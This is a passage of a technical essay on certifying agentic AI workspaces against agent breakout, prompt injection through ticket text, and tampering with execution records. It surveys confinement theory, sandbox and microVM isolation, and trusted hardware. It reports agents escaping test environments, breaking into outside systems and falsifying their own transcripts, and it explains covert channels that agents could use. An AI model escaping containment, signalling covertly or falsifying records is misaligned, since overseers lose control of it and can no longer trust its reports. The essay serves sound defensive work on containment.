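# Certification requirements for agentic workspaces: resisting agent breakout, external compromise and tampering with execution records

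## What an agentic workspace is and what a certificate would claim

An AI agent is a program that carries out actions chosen by an AI model, usually a large language model. An agentic workspace is the environment in which agents run, including its files, tools, credentials, network routes and record store. Firms use these workspaces for long tasks with little supervision, such as repairing software or updating business records. A certificate for a workspace would be an assessor's time-limited statement that a defined system met stated requirements under a stated threat model. Customers, insurers and regulators could then rely on the assessor's examination instead of repeating it.

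Governments have begun to publish advice on AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies, covers the design and operation of agents in general. A November 2026 companion, *Securing AI testing environments*, covers containing agents during tests of their cyber capabilities but excludes production environments. Canada's national AI safety institute has also issued containment guidance that organisations can adapt to their own level of risk, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*. Certification needs requirements that a workspace either meets or fails, because advice that each organisation adapts for itself gives an outsider little to check.

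### How an agent works

Every agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools to form a prompt, the text that the model receives. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to run a command. The agent executes the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns an answer with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

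The model only produces text. Other software carries out the actions specified in that text, such as changing files or sending messages to servers. The harness is the software that runs the loop. The prompt is not a reliable history of the work. When it grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. A firm that wants to know what an agent did therefore needs a separate execution record, which stores the agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and effects.

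The workspace surrounds the harness and supplies the machine, the credentials, the network rules and the record store. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a harness does not provide isolation by itself; isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it. For example, Codex's sandbox, a restricted area for running commands, covers its built-in command tool, but tools that the user connects from other servers have to enforce their own limits. Some vendors now sell or publish designs for the whole environment, such as the managed virtual machines in NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories*.

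### An example: ten agents for a week

Suppose a software firm has ten agents spend a week fixing a backlog of bugs in its product. Each agent takes a ticket, finds the bug, writes a fix, runs the tests and proposes the change to a human, who decides whether to merge it. The agents work separately, day and night, and use four services.

| Service | What each agent may do | What the firm wants to rule out |
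|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Read the code, write to its own branch | Merging a change into the released product |
| Package mirror, an internal copy of public software libraries | Download libraries | Reaching the internet through the mirror, or leaving messages there for other agents |
| Ticket system, where customers also write | Read and answer its own tickets | Altering other tickets, or disclosing private code in an answer |
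| Record store | Nothing directly; the harness adds entries | Changing or deleting entries |

The mirror has an internet connection because it must fetch new libraries. The model runs at an outside provider, so prompts and tool results leave the firm all week. The ticket system exposes the agents to text from strangers. The work needs each of these connections, so an assessor could not just ask the firm to cut them. If each of the ten agents makes one tool call a minute, the week produces 10 × 60 × 24 × 7 = 100,800 calls, far more than the firm's staff could read individually.

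### Why open-ended work is harder to certify than a fixed program

The developers of a conventional program decide in advance what it will do with each kind of input, and an assessor can examine those decisions. An agent chooses its actions at run time. OpenAI illustrates the difference with a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. A human invoice clerk would recognise renewal as a new commitment and ask somebody. A fixed program would stop because its rules do not cover renewals. An agent may infer that renewing the subscription helps to get invoices processed, and attempt the payment. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, although nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract.

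An unintended capability is something an agent can do in a workspace although nobody meant to permit it. Such capabilities often come from combining permitted actions. Access to sensitive data and the ability to message customers may each be acceptable, but an agent with both can disclose the data. Checking tools one at a time will miss this, and checking every combination is infeasible. An agent that makes 20 calls to four services can call them in 4²⁰ different sequences, about 1.1 trillion, without counting differences in what it requests. An agent stuck on a ticket also tries whatever might work rather than choosing calls at random, so a sequence that is rare in testing can become likely in use.

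The workspace also changes while the assessor is examining it, as the provider updates the model and new tickets arrive. Many agents get tools from outside servers through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and Bolin notes that these servers can change their list of tools during a session. A connection that can only read data today may be able to write data after an update.

Little research addresses this last difficulty. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of 262 papers on validating agents, concludes that the object of assurance has shifted from the correctness of separate components to "bounded acceptable behavior over time". Of those papers, 105 mainly concern the evaluation of behaviour and only 14 concern whether results stay valid over time, as a certificate with an expiry date has to assume they do.

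It is more realistic to certify limits that hold whatever the agents choose, because an assessor in this position can hardly certify that ten agents will make good choices for a week. The three properties below are such limits.

### The three properties

**Resistance to breakout.** Breakout means that an agent reaches files, networks, systems or other agents that its operator meant to keep from it. An unintended capability is any effect that an agent can bring about through some sequence of calls but that the firm does not permit. An agent breaks out when it uses such a capability to cross a boundary of the workspace. The firm must therefore write down which effects it permits before any test begins. For example, if nobody has decided whether agents may leave each other notes on the package mirror, a test cannot determine whether an agent that does so has broken out.

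**Resistance to external compromise.** External compromise means that an outsider takes control of the workspace or an agent in it. The outsider may use conventional software attacks or prompt injection, which means redirecting an agent by planting instructions in content it reads. In the example, the outsider could plant them in a customer's ticket. A requirement against prompt injection can be either that the agent never obeys planted text, which is a claim about the model, or that an agent which does obey still cannot complete a harmful action. OpenAI takes the second approach in its example of a coding agent that finds instructions in a repository to install an unapproved library and switch off a security test. The agent may waste time or propose a bad change, but repository rules stop the change before it reaches production. A workspace assessor can test those rules without predicting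 what the model will do.

**Integrity of records.** The execution record should be tamper-evident, so that a checker can detect alteration or deletion even if nothing prevents it. It should also be indexed by agent, session and step, so that a reviewer with 100,800 entries can retrieve everything about one action. An unaltered record may still be incomplete, and a complete one may contain a false explanation written by the agent. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, treats the integrity of a stored item and the capture of events as separate claims, and lists the validity of a record's meaning as a recurring limitation.

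Failure in any of these can undo the others. If one of the ten agents finds that the package mirror will forward its requests to the internet, it has broken out, and an outsider can now send replies that enter its prompt. An outsider can also redirect an agent through a ticket, and the agent then starts probing limits that its own task gave it no reason to test. In both cases the firm depends on the execution record to find out what happened. If an agent has obtained a credential for the record store, it can remove the entries, and the firm won't know which agent to stop or which credentials to revoke. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that nobody can contain what they cannot see, and that detection has fallen behind the capabilities of agents. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI got out through an internal package service and broke into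 the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### The parts of a certificate

A certificate for the example workspace might read: "The firm's workspace, version 3.2, configured as in the annex, met requirements 1 to 14 against the adversaries described in the threat model. The certificate is valid for six months or until a listed change occurs." Nearly all the difficulty lies in defining the configuration, requirements, threat model and listed changes it refers to.

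The *target of evaluation* is the exact system, version and configuration that the certificate covers. The assessor has to say whether it includes the package mirror and the model provider. When a provider runs the whole agent platform, OpenAI assigns much of the responsibility for isolation to the provider, while the customer still decides who may invoke the agent and which data it may use. The customer may then be unable to see part of the infrastructure. A certificate that covered the agents' virtual machines but not the mirror would be accurate but of little use to the firm, because the mirror is the most likely way for an agent to break out.

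A *threat model* lists the adversaries, what they can do and what the assessor assumes they cannot do. In the example, the adversaries would be the agents themselves, the customers who write tickets, attackers on the internet and perhaps the firm's own administrators. The threat model should also state how capable the agents are, since a workspace that contained one generation of models may not contain the next. *Securing AI testing environments* cautions against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model, which is a good reason to include agents that actively look for a way out.

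A *requirement* is a sentence that a test or an inspection can show to be false, such as "No agent can send data to a destination outside the approved list, whether directly or through another service." To check that requirement, the assessor would have to examine the mirror. "The workspace is secure" is too vague to be a requirement.

*Evidence* has to support each requirement separately, and public documents will seldom provide enough. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agent systems. Of these, 40 clearly showed control over tool use and 37 clearly showed monitoring. Only 6 made clear at what point a person or a rule could stop an action, and only 2 made clear how the operator could recover from a wrong one. The sample favoured documents rich in technical detail, so a typical document probably contains less.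 The counts cover only what companies and researchers publish. Undisclosed controls may well exist, but an assessor would need access to the system itself to find them.

The *assessor* is the person or body that examines the evidence and signs the certificate. Assessors can be more or less independent, and the terms of their work affect how far others can trust their signature. METR's investigation at OpenAI was not a certification, but its published terms illustrate this. Three researchers spent six days on the premises. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. METR also acknowledged that its concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of its judgement calls. A certificate should also disclose terms like these.

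The *period of validity* needs to depend on changes to the workspace as well as a date. OpenAI advises a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment that could change its impact. Read strictly, a certificate for an exact configuration could lapse within an hour if a tool server changed its list of tools. The firm can avoid this by freezing the configuration for the week and blocking new tools until somebody has reviewed them. Alternatively, the assessor can certify a range of conditions, such as any ticket text and any model up to a stated level of capability. Such a certificate would be much more useful to the firm but much harder to support with evidence.

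### Certifying a workspace, an agent or an organisation

A certificate for an agent concerns the model with its instructions and harness. The assessor might measure how often the agent obeys planted instructions or stops when a task proves impossible. The results are rates that apply to one version of the agent. Existing schemes such as AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, start from the agent as a product. A certificate for an organisation concerns people and procedures, such as whether staff review access rights and know whom to call when an alarm goes off. A workspace certificate concerns what agents can reach from inside, what outsiders can do to the environment, and whether the records can be trusted.

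Good results in one of these do not carry over to another. Shi and DiFranzo observe that a model may do well on a benchmark while the deployed harness gives it overly broad credentials. They write of permissions, sandboxes and traces: "None of these properties belongs to the language model alone." The main argument for certifying workspaces separately from agents is that an agent that is harmless in the firm's workspace can be dangerous in another firm's.

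The workspace cannot be assessed entirely separately from its agents and the organisation running it, however. Whether a barrier holds depends partly on the skill of the agents behind it, so the assessor has to test with real agents and say which ones. An organisation can also defeat a sound workspace by ignoring its alarms or handing out the administrator's password. A workspace certificate must therefore list its assumptions about the agents and the organisation. In the example of the ten agents, one assumption might be that only two named administrators hold the key to the record store. If a third person gets the key, the assessor's statement no longer applies, even though the software is the same.

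### The kinds of evidence

Evidence for such a certificate comes from several fields, each with its own limits. A formal proof can cover every possible sequence of calls, but it applies to a mathematical description of the workspace, which the real one may not match. Analysis of isolation technology identifies the hardware and software that must work correctly for a barrier to hold. Cryptography can expose changes to a stored record as long as the adversary does not have the keys, though it cannot supply entries that were never written. In controlled experiments, researchers have agents or attackers try to get past a workspace's defenses. A success proves that the defenses can be beaten, but a failure shows only that these agents or attackers did not find a way in the time they had. Surveys and incident reports cover workspaces in actual use but omit whatever nobody noticed. Older certification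 schemes have the longest history, so researchers can check whether certified products resisted attack, although few of those products had to contain something that was searching for a way out.

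## What theory and formal proof can show about confinement

The problem of running a program that may be hostile is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. An attacker might have a legitimate account, so guarding the machine from outsiders was not enough. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gave a specialist panel's recommendations. The panel put little trust in "tiger teams", groups who try to break into a system to test it, because a team's failure to break in does not show that the system is secure. It wanted a design whose security properties could be proved.

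### The reference monitor

The panel's design centres on a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. It has to meet three conditions:

- Nothing can tamper with it.
- The system invokes it on every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

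Without the third condition, nobody could know that the monitor works correctly in every case. Anderson used the conditions to explain why the Air Force could not certify GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check when it worked on the user's behalf. The operating system could not itself qualify as the monitor because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was too big to analyse.

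Li, Huang and colleagues apply the same conditions to coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026). Rules written in the prompt meet none of them. In tests of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, they found that access checks were built into individual tools, so an agent could use one tool to make a file change that another had refused. For the firm with ten agents, the rule against merging code therefore belongs in the repository server or in a gateway in front of it, where it applies whichever tool the agent uses. One advantage of a gateway is that it can be a small program.

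Anderson's concept assumes correct identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. In the example, identification is the assumption most likely to fail. If the ten agents share a credential, no monitor can enforce the rule that each answers only its own tickets.

### The confinement problem

A reference monitor controls which objects a program can use, but not what the program does with information it has legitimately read. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could give data to somebody else's program and be sure the program would not pass the data on. The firm has the same problem when it lets an agent read its private code.

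Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- *Storage* that the confined program can write and an unconfined program can read, such as a temporary file.
- *Legitimate channels*, such as the bill for the service, which its owner has to see and which could carry a hidden message.
- *Covert channels*, which nobody intended for communication at all. For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads the machine while another program watches the machine's speed.

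Later writers often count misused storage as a covert channel too.

The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. Lampson considered this impractical, and the ten agents could not work under it. He proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. This rule applies to the package mirror, which has an internet connection. An assessor must either examine the mirror as part of the trusted computing base (everything whose failure would break the security claim) or treat it as a possible way out.

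Covert channels are harder to deal with. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find all of them in even a moderately complex system. He suggested that the customer could dictate the confined program's visible behaviour, for instance by having the system slow the program to a fixed pace. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

How much a limit helps depends on the size of the secret. Suppose an agent makes one call a minute and can signal one bit by making each call slightly early or late. Copying 100 megabytes of source code at that rate would take about 1,500 years, but a 256-bit key would take a little over four hours. A certificate could reasonably accept such a channel for the code while requiring the firm to keep keys out of the agents' reach.

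### Why no general procedure can decide what may leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *On Protection in Operating Systems* that no tool can work out, for every possible set of access rules, whether an agent could ever obtain a forbidden right.

Their model uses a table with a row for every user or program and a column for everything it might access. Each cell lists rights, such as read or write. Commands change the table if certain rights are present. For example, an agent that owns a file may give another agent the right to read it. Commands can also create new rows and columns. The safety question is whether some sequence of commands can put a particular right into a cell that lacks it.

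The proof shows that such a table can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each position on the tape gets its own row and column, and a right in the cell where they meet represents the symbol there. Another right marks the machine's current position and state. Commands imitate the machine's moves and create a new row and column when the machine needs more tape. The proof sets up the commands so that a chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its accepting state. Since no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, no algorithm can decide safety for every set of access rules.

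A particular workspace may still be safe and possible to analyse despite the undecidability result. The question becomes decidable if each command makes only one elementary change. It is also decidable if commands cannot create anything, though the calculation can still be very long. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder published in 1976, in which the time needed to decide security grows in proportion to the system's size.

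The firm can therefore make its workspace much easier to certify by fixing the agents and credentials in advance, rather than letting agents start new agents or issue credentials to each other during the week. Even with both fixed, there are too many cases to check one by one. Ten agents and four services give a table of 14 rows and 14 columns. With three possible rights in each cell, the table has 588 yes-or-no entries and 2⁵⁸⁸ possible states, or about 10¹⁷⁷.

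The assessor can make the problem manageable by also assuming that agents never lose a right, then applying every command repeatedly until no new right appears. This takes at most 588 additions. If no command requires a right to be absent, the result includes every right that an agent could obtain. It may also include combinations of rights that could never occur, for example because one credential always expires before the agent receives the next.

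People also make mistakes in proofs like these. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected two errors in the original paper, one in the analysis of commands that make a single change. As far as they knew, nobody had reported either error before.

### Finding unintended capabilities with a graph

The same approach can find many unintended capabilities. The assessor draws a graph with a point for each agent, service and outside party. An arrow runs from an agent to a service if the agent can write to it, and from a service to an agent if the agent can read from it. The assessor starts at one agent and follows the arrows, marking every point reached, until there are no new points to mark. The assessor does not need to check each of section one's 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 calls, because the search determines only where information could end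 up, whatever the order of the calls.

Suppose the package mirror includes a cache where each of the ten agents can save packages and read those that others have saved. Each agent can then send information to the other nine, which creates 10 × 9 = 90 directed channels, even though no rule in the workspace lets agents talk to each other. The firm granted only 20 permissions, ten to write and ten to read, and each looks harmless by itself. With 100 agents, 200 permissions would create 9,900 channels. Agents have already communicated through a shared package service in practice.

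The graph also shows that a customer who plants instructions in one ticket could influence the agent that reads it and, through the cache, the other nine. If only the firm's staff can add packages, the agents lose their ten write permissions and all 90 channels through the cache disappear. Timing channels could remain, because ten agents using one service can still affect its speed.

OpenAI's guidance for enterprises defines three terms for assessing what an agent could do. It does not present them as calculations on a graph, but an assessor could use them that way:

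| Term | OpenAI's definition | Calculation on the graph | Result for one agent in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | The data, systems, actions and destinations available to the agent | Follow all arrows from the agent, and add the data it can read | The code, its tickets, the cache, the other agents and the customers; also the internet, if the mirror forwards requests |
| Effective blast radius | The harm still possible after controls take effect | Remove arrows that working controls block, search again and estimate the harm | With a read-only cache, the agent can no longer influence the others through it, but can still disclose code to customers |
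| Maximum completed effect | The most consequential outcome before another independent decision | Stop each path where a person or an independent rule must approve the next step | Private code sent to a customer, since a human approves merges but nobody approves ticket answers |

The graph cannot supply the estimate of harm. It also flags connections that the work requires. Every agent has to read code and answer customers, so the graph always contains a path from the code to the customers, even when an answer contains nothing private. The firm could have a person approve each answer, or it could have the coding agent pass one of four fixed statuses, such as "repaired" or "more information needed", to a separate program that writes the answer without access to the code. The status would carry at most two bits per ticket, an application of Lampson's idea of limiting a channel's capacity.

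General-purpose tools make this kind of analysis harder, because an agent that can run any command and open any network connection has arrows to almost everything. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system where an agent declares its task in advance and receives only the narrow functions that task needs. They recognise that these functions must not combine into something as powerful as the general ones they replace. The design also relies on the declarations and policies coming from a trusted source. The firm would still have to do the difficult work of deciding which functions a task needs.

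A graph contains only the connections someone has put in it, so the search will miss a bug in the mirror that lets agents send requests to arbitrary addresses. Ruling out such bugs requires a proof about the software itself.

### What proofs about kernels establish

A formal proof about software shows that a program meets a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what it may do. A program called a proof checker verifies each step. The kernel is an obvious subject for such proofs because it controls the whole machine and keeps other programs apart.

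seL4 is a small kernel whose developers proved that its C code behaves only as its specification allows. Further proofs show that, in a suitably configured system, a program cannot change or read data without the right to do so. These results assume that the hardware behaves as modelled, that the start-up code is correct, and that devices with direct access to memory stay within their limits. Whoever configures the system must also hand out the rights as intended. The proof about reading data excludes timing channels, so one program might still signal to another by varying how long its work takes.

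The assumption about configuration matters a great deal for the ten agents. If the firm puts each agent in a separate compartment on seL4 but gives all ten access to the shared cache, the kernel will enforce those permissions correctly and leave all 90 channels open.

Proofs like this have taken a lot of work. Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). AI models have begun to reduce that work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs suit language models because the checker rejects any nonsense they write and they can try again. The checker is also small, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

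Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel used in teaching. The proof took 102 days, including building its framework, and is 1.6 million lines long for a kernel of 6,657 lines. It covers the compiled program directly, so nobody needs to trust the compiler. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall approach themselves and were closely involved in the specifications.

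One part of the theorem comes close to what a workspace certificate needs. It implies that an unverified program run in a sandbox on xv6 cannot modify files, except through files already open when it starts. This holds however capable or hostile the program is. The exception again depends on configuration, since somebody decides which files to leave open.

The theorem does not rule out one process leaking data to another, or guarantee that the system will keep making progress. It also depends on a model of the processor and other hardware. During the work, the two researchers found 11 bugs in xv6. They also found one in the processor model published by RISC-V International, the body responsible for that processor design, so relying on such models carries some risk.

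### The library proofs of October 2026

Kernels are only part of the software in a workspace. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. This greatly increases the amount of ordinary software with machine-checked proofs. The proofs cover less than the phrase "verified library" might suggest.

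*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project built on fuzz harnesses, the short programs that many open-source developers already use to feed a library random data and see whether it crashes. The project combined each library with its harness and automatically generated a mathematical statement that the resulting program never crashes. Claude then wrote a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and a proof checker verified it. The project covered 239 harnesses this way and found hundreds of bugs.

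Each proof shows that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without memory errors or failures of its built-in checks. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, and they assume that the models of the processor and Linux are accurate. Most servers use other processors, but work on those has started. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on the widely used x86 design.

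The more serious limitation is that a harness usually calls the library in one fixed order. Lim and colleagues' example is a small library that opens a block of data, reads from it and closes it. The harness reads only once, and the proof that it never crashes is correct. But a program that asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block will read 16 bytes past the end. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that cover every legal sequence of calls, and have released them for 29 libraries as a challenge for others to prove.

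When Claude found a bug, it repaired the library and proved the repaired version. An assessor would therefore have to check that the workspace runs that version, since the one published online may differ. The firm would also need to compare how its own software and the harness call the library.

For the ten agents, these proofs would mainly reduce the risk of external compromise through a malformed file. They would do little to prevent an agent from misusing permissions it already has.

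### Using a proof in a certificate

Unlike a test, a theorem about every possible program also applies to future agents, provided its assumptions remain true. A more capable agent would have to get around one of those assumptions, so the certificate needs to list each one and what supports it.

Anderson asked for two things before certification: a proof that the model of the system is secure, and a demonstration that the real system matches the model. The second is where other evidence has to come in. For the example workspace, the division might look like this:

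| What a proof could show | What it would assume | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's program cannot write to another's memory | The hardware matches its model | Analysis and testing of the actual processor |
| No path leads from an agent to the released product without human approval | The graph includes every connection | Inspection of the live settings, and attempts by agents to find other routes |
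| A library does not crash on inputs under 64 megabytes | The workspace calls it as the proof describes | Review of the software that uses the library |
| The mirror fetches only approved packages | "Approved" means what the firm intended | Human review of the specification |

Testing remains useful for software that has a formal proof. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker that runs inside the Linux kernel and reports testing it on about 64 million deliberately altered proofs. The checker never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The paper notes that such tests cannot strengthen the proof, but do check its assumptions, such as that the compiled program behaves as the mathematical model predicts.

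After any update to the compiled program or its settings, somebody must check whether the proof still applies. This would once have made proofs impractical for software that changes every few weeks. If AI models can quickly repair the proof for each update, the firm could require a new proof before installing it, and human reviewers could spend their time on the specification and assumptions.

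## What kernel and hardware isolation protect, and from whom

Few workspaces run on a formally verified kernel such as seL4. Most rely on ordinary kernels, hypervisors and processors to contain the agent, so an assessor must work out which of these would have to fail before the agent could get out. The assessor must also check which side each boundary protects. A virtual machine can keep an agent away from the firm's servers and still leave the agent's files and execution records open to whoever runs those servers.

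### Five layers of isolation

A program must ask the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data. This request is called a system call. The layers below differ mainly in which software handles these requests and how much of that software the agent shares with the host, the machine that runs the workspace. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper about a lightweight sandbox for agents, gives the start-up times.

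| Layer | What enforces the boundary | What the agent shares with the host | A single failure that could open it | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-call and file rules | Host kernel | The kernel, and every file and service the rules allow | A kernel bug or a missing rule | About 6 ms (Sandlock) |
| Container | Host kernel | The kernel | A kernel bug, or a host folder shared by mistake | About 300 ms (Docker) |
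| User-space kernel | A program that stands in for the kernel | A few filtered calls to the host kernel | A bug in the stand-in kernel | About 200 ms (gVisor) |
| MicroVM | A hypervisor and the processor's virtualisation features | The hypervisor, its virtual devices and the hardware | A bug in the hypervisor or a virtual device | About 100 ms (Firecracker) |
| Separate physical machine | Physical separation and network equipment | The network and the services on it | A wrong network rule, or a flaw in a connected service | Depends on how the firm resets the machine |

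The lightest layer consists of rules that the host's kernel applies to a process. On Linux, seccomp filters the system calls a process may make, and Landlock limits the files and network ports it may use. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes an open-source sandbox that relies on Landlock, with limits that last as long as the process does. Sandlock combines seccomp and Landlock. The kernel enforces rules the firm can fix in advance, such as which folders an agent may write to. A small supervisor program outside the sandbox decides whatever depends on run-time details, such as the address a connection would reach.

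Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on Sandlock, such as reading a forbidden file or contacting an unlisted server, and all ten gave the results the rules required. The checks tested the rules and did not include attacks on the kernel. Wang and Zheng assume that the host kernel and the supervisor are sound, and recommend a microVM where hostile customers share a machine. Sandlock will not start on a kernel that lacks the features it needs. A sandbox that silently applied weaker rules instead could pass on the assessor's machine and protect much less on an older one.

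A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, other processes and the network. The kernel it shares with the host provides this view, so a bug in that kernel could expose the host and every other container on it. In a database test, Docker handled about 76% as many requests as the unprotected machine, while Sandlock showed no measurable loss.

gVisor reduces the agent's contact with the host kernel. It puts a component named the Sentry in between, which handles each system call with its own versions of Linux networking, file systems and memory management. As Docker explains, the Sentry turns to the host kernel only when it must, for instance to write to a disk, and filters those requests heavily. Pillar Security's *your ai agent will run untrusted code now what* points out that the boundary then depends on gVisor's own correctness. Some build tools also run slowly or not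 at all, because they depend on details of the real kernel.

A microVM has its own complete kernel, so an agent that exploits a bug in that kernel gains control only of its own virtual machine. The agent still needs a network, a disk and perhaps a screen, and software on the host handles the data passing through each. In an August 2026 trial by the security firm Trail of Bits, an AI model escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times but could not escape Firecracker, a hypervisor with far fewer shared devices (*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, 2026). "Runs in a virtual machine" is therefore too vague for a certificate. The target of evaluation should name the hypervisor and the enabled devices, and the requirements should set a deadline for installing patches.

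A separate physical machine shares no kernel or hypervisor with anything else, but it costs more and takes longer to replace. Like a verified kernel, it leaves open any channel through a shared service, such as the package mirror's cache.

The start-up times give the firm little reason to choose a weak boundary. Each agent makes 10,080 tool calls in the week. Starting a fresh Docker container for every call would take about 50 minutes of the 168 hours, or 0.5%, and a microVM that lasts all week starts only once. Start-up time matters more to a developer who waits while an agent runs dozens of commands a minute.

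A layer may also separate some things and not others. If ten agents run inside a single microVM, a hypervisor separates them from the host, but only their shared kernel separates them from each other. An assessor should name the boundary for each pair: agent and host, agent and agent, and agent and record store. Operators can combine layers, for example by applying Landlock rules to each agent inside its own microVM.

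### Protecting the contents from the host

All these layers protect the host from the agent. Whoever controls the host can still read a container's files or a virtual machine's memory, and alter the stored records of what the agents did. This matters if the firm rents its servers, or if its threat model includes its own administrators.

A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that protects in the opposite direction, shielding code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA each protect a whole virtual machine this way, and NVIDIA's H100 extends similar protection to work on the graphics processor. The host should not be able to read or change what is inside the protected virtual machine, but it can still slow or stop it because it supplies the memory and processor time.

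The protection would be of little use to a distant customer who could not tell a protected machine from an imitation. Remote attestation solves this with a signed hardware report on what software the machine loaded:

1. As the protected machine starts, trusted firmware computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the software and start-up settings.
2. The customer, or anyone else who wants to check, sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
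3. The platform puts the fingerprint and the number into a report and signs it with a key that the processor's manufacturer vouches for.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.
5. If both are right, the customer releases the data or credentials that the machine needs.

Attestation could let customers check that a firm still runs the certified version of a workspace. Without it, a customer cannot tell in June whether the firm still runs the version 3.2 that an assessor examined in March. If the certificate listed the expected fingerprint, the customer could check it on any day without trusting the firm. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for regulators, who could verify how a company's agents behaved without seeing the model's weights. Several regulators can check the same report without trusting each other.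 In the prototype, on Intel TDX and an H100, attestation added less than 1% to the running time.

The fingerprint identifies the software but does not measure its quality, so a machine that loads a package mirror with a serious bug will still produce a valid report. An agent may also take over the software after it has loaded, and the report includes later changes to settings only if the designers arranged to measure them.

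A trusted execution environment used alone could make breakout harder to notice, because it would shield the agent from the host's monitoring even when the agent misbehaves. If the supervisor that enforces the rules runs in the same protected machine, an agent that takes over that machine's kernel also controls the supervisor.

### How Airlock separates the agent from its supervisor

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses two protected virtual machines on Arm CCA. One holds the agent and its tools. The other, called the Airlock machine, holds the supervisor, the policies, the credentials and the software that writes the execution record. The processor and its firmware separate the two machines from each other and from the host.

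The agent's machine has no usable network connection or disk of its own. When the agent tries to open a secure web connection, the request passes to the Airlock machine through memory that only the two machines share. The supervisor checks the destination against the policy. The Airlock machine then sends a record of the connection to a ledger run by an outside service and waits for a receipt before opening it. The agent holds only a fake credential, which the supervisor replaces with the real one if the policy allows the request. File requests go through a similar check but don't wait for the ledger.

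Abdollahi and colleagues use an unusually demanding threat model, in which the agent has already taken over its own machine, including the kernel, and the host is hostile and may be helping it. Even then, the agent should reach only approved files and destinations and should be unable to read the stored credentials or change the records. If the agent also took over the Airlock machine, the policies and credentials would no longer be safe, but earlier records would survive in the outside ledger, except for some entries from the last few seconds.

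These results depend on the hardware, the firmware and everything in the Airlock machine working correctly. This trusted computing base is large because it includes a Linux kernel, which has far more code than the operating system that Anderson's panel considered too big to analyse in 1972. But the agent can directly reach only a small part of it, through one device for files and one for network traffic. The design also depends on the user choosing sensible policies. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial of service and misuse of services that the policy allows. Some timing channels remain, and stored data needs separate protection against someone restoring an old copy of the disk.

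The prototype ran 12 agent tasks six times each. The average task took 85.7 seconds with the agent and supervisor in one virtual machine, 91.4 seconds with Airlock, and 95.0 seconds with both Airlock and the outside ledger. Work on the local machine took a third longer, but users would hardly notice because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Network throughput between the two machines was 51–70% lower than between two programs in one machine, which would matter more for tasks that move a lot of data.

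No commercial processor with Arm CCA was available, so the researchers emulated it in software on a small development board. The timings are therefore approximate, and the case for Airlock's security rests on analysis of its design rather than attempts to break it. Versions for Intel and AMD processors would need those companies' cooperation. A firm could not buy this arrangement for its ten agents today, but an assessor could already ask which controls would still work if an agent gained full control of its virtual machine.

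### What attacks on protected hardware exclude from a claim

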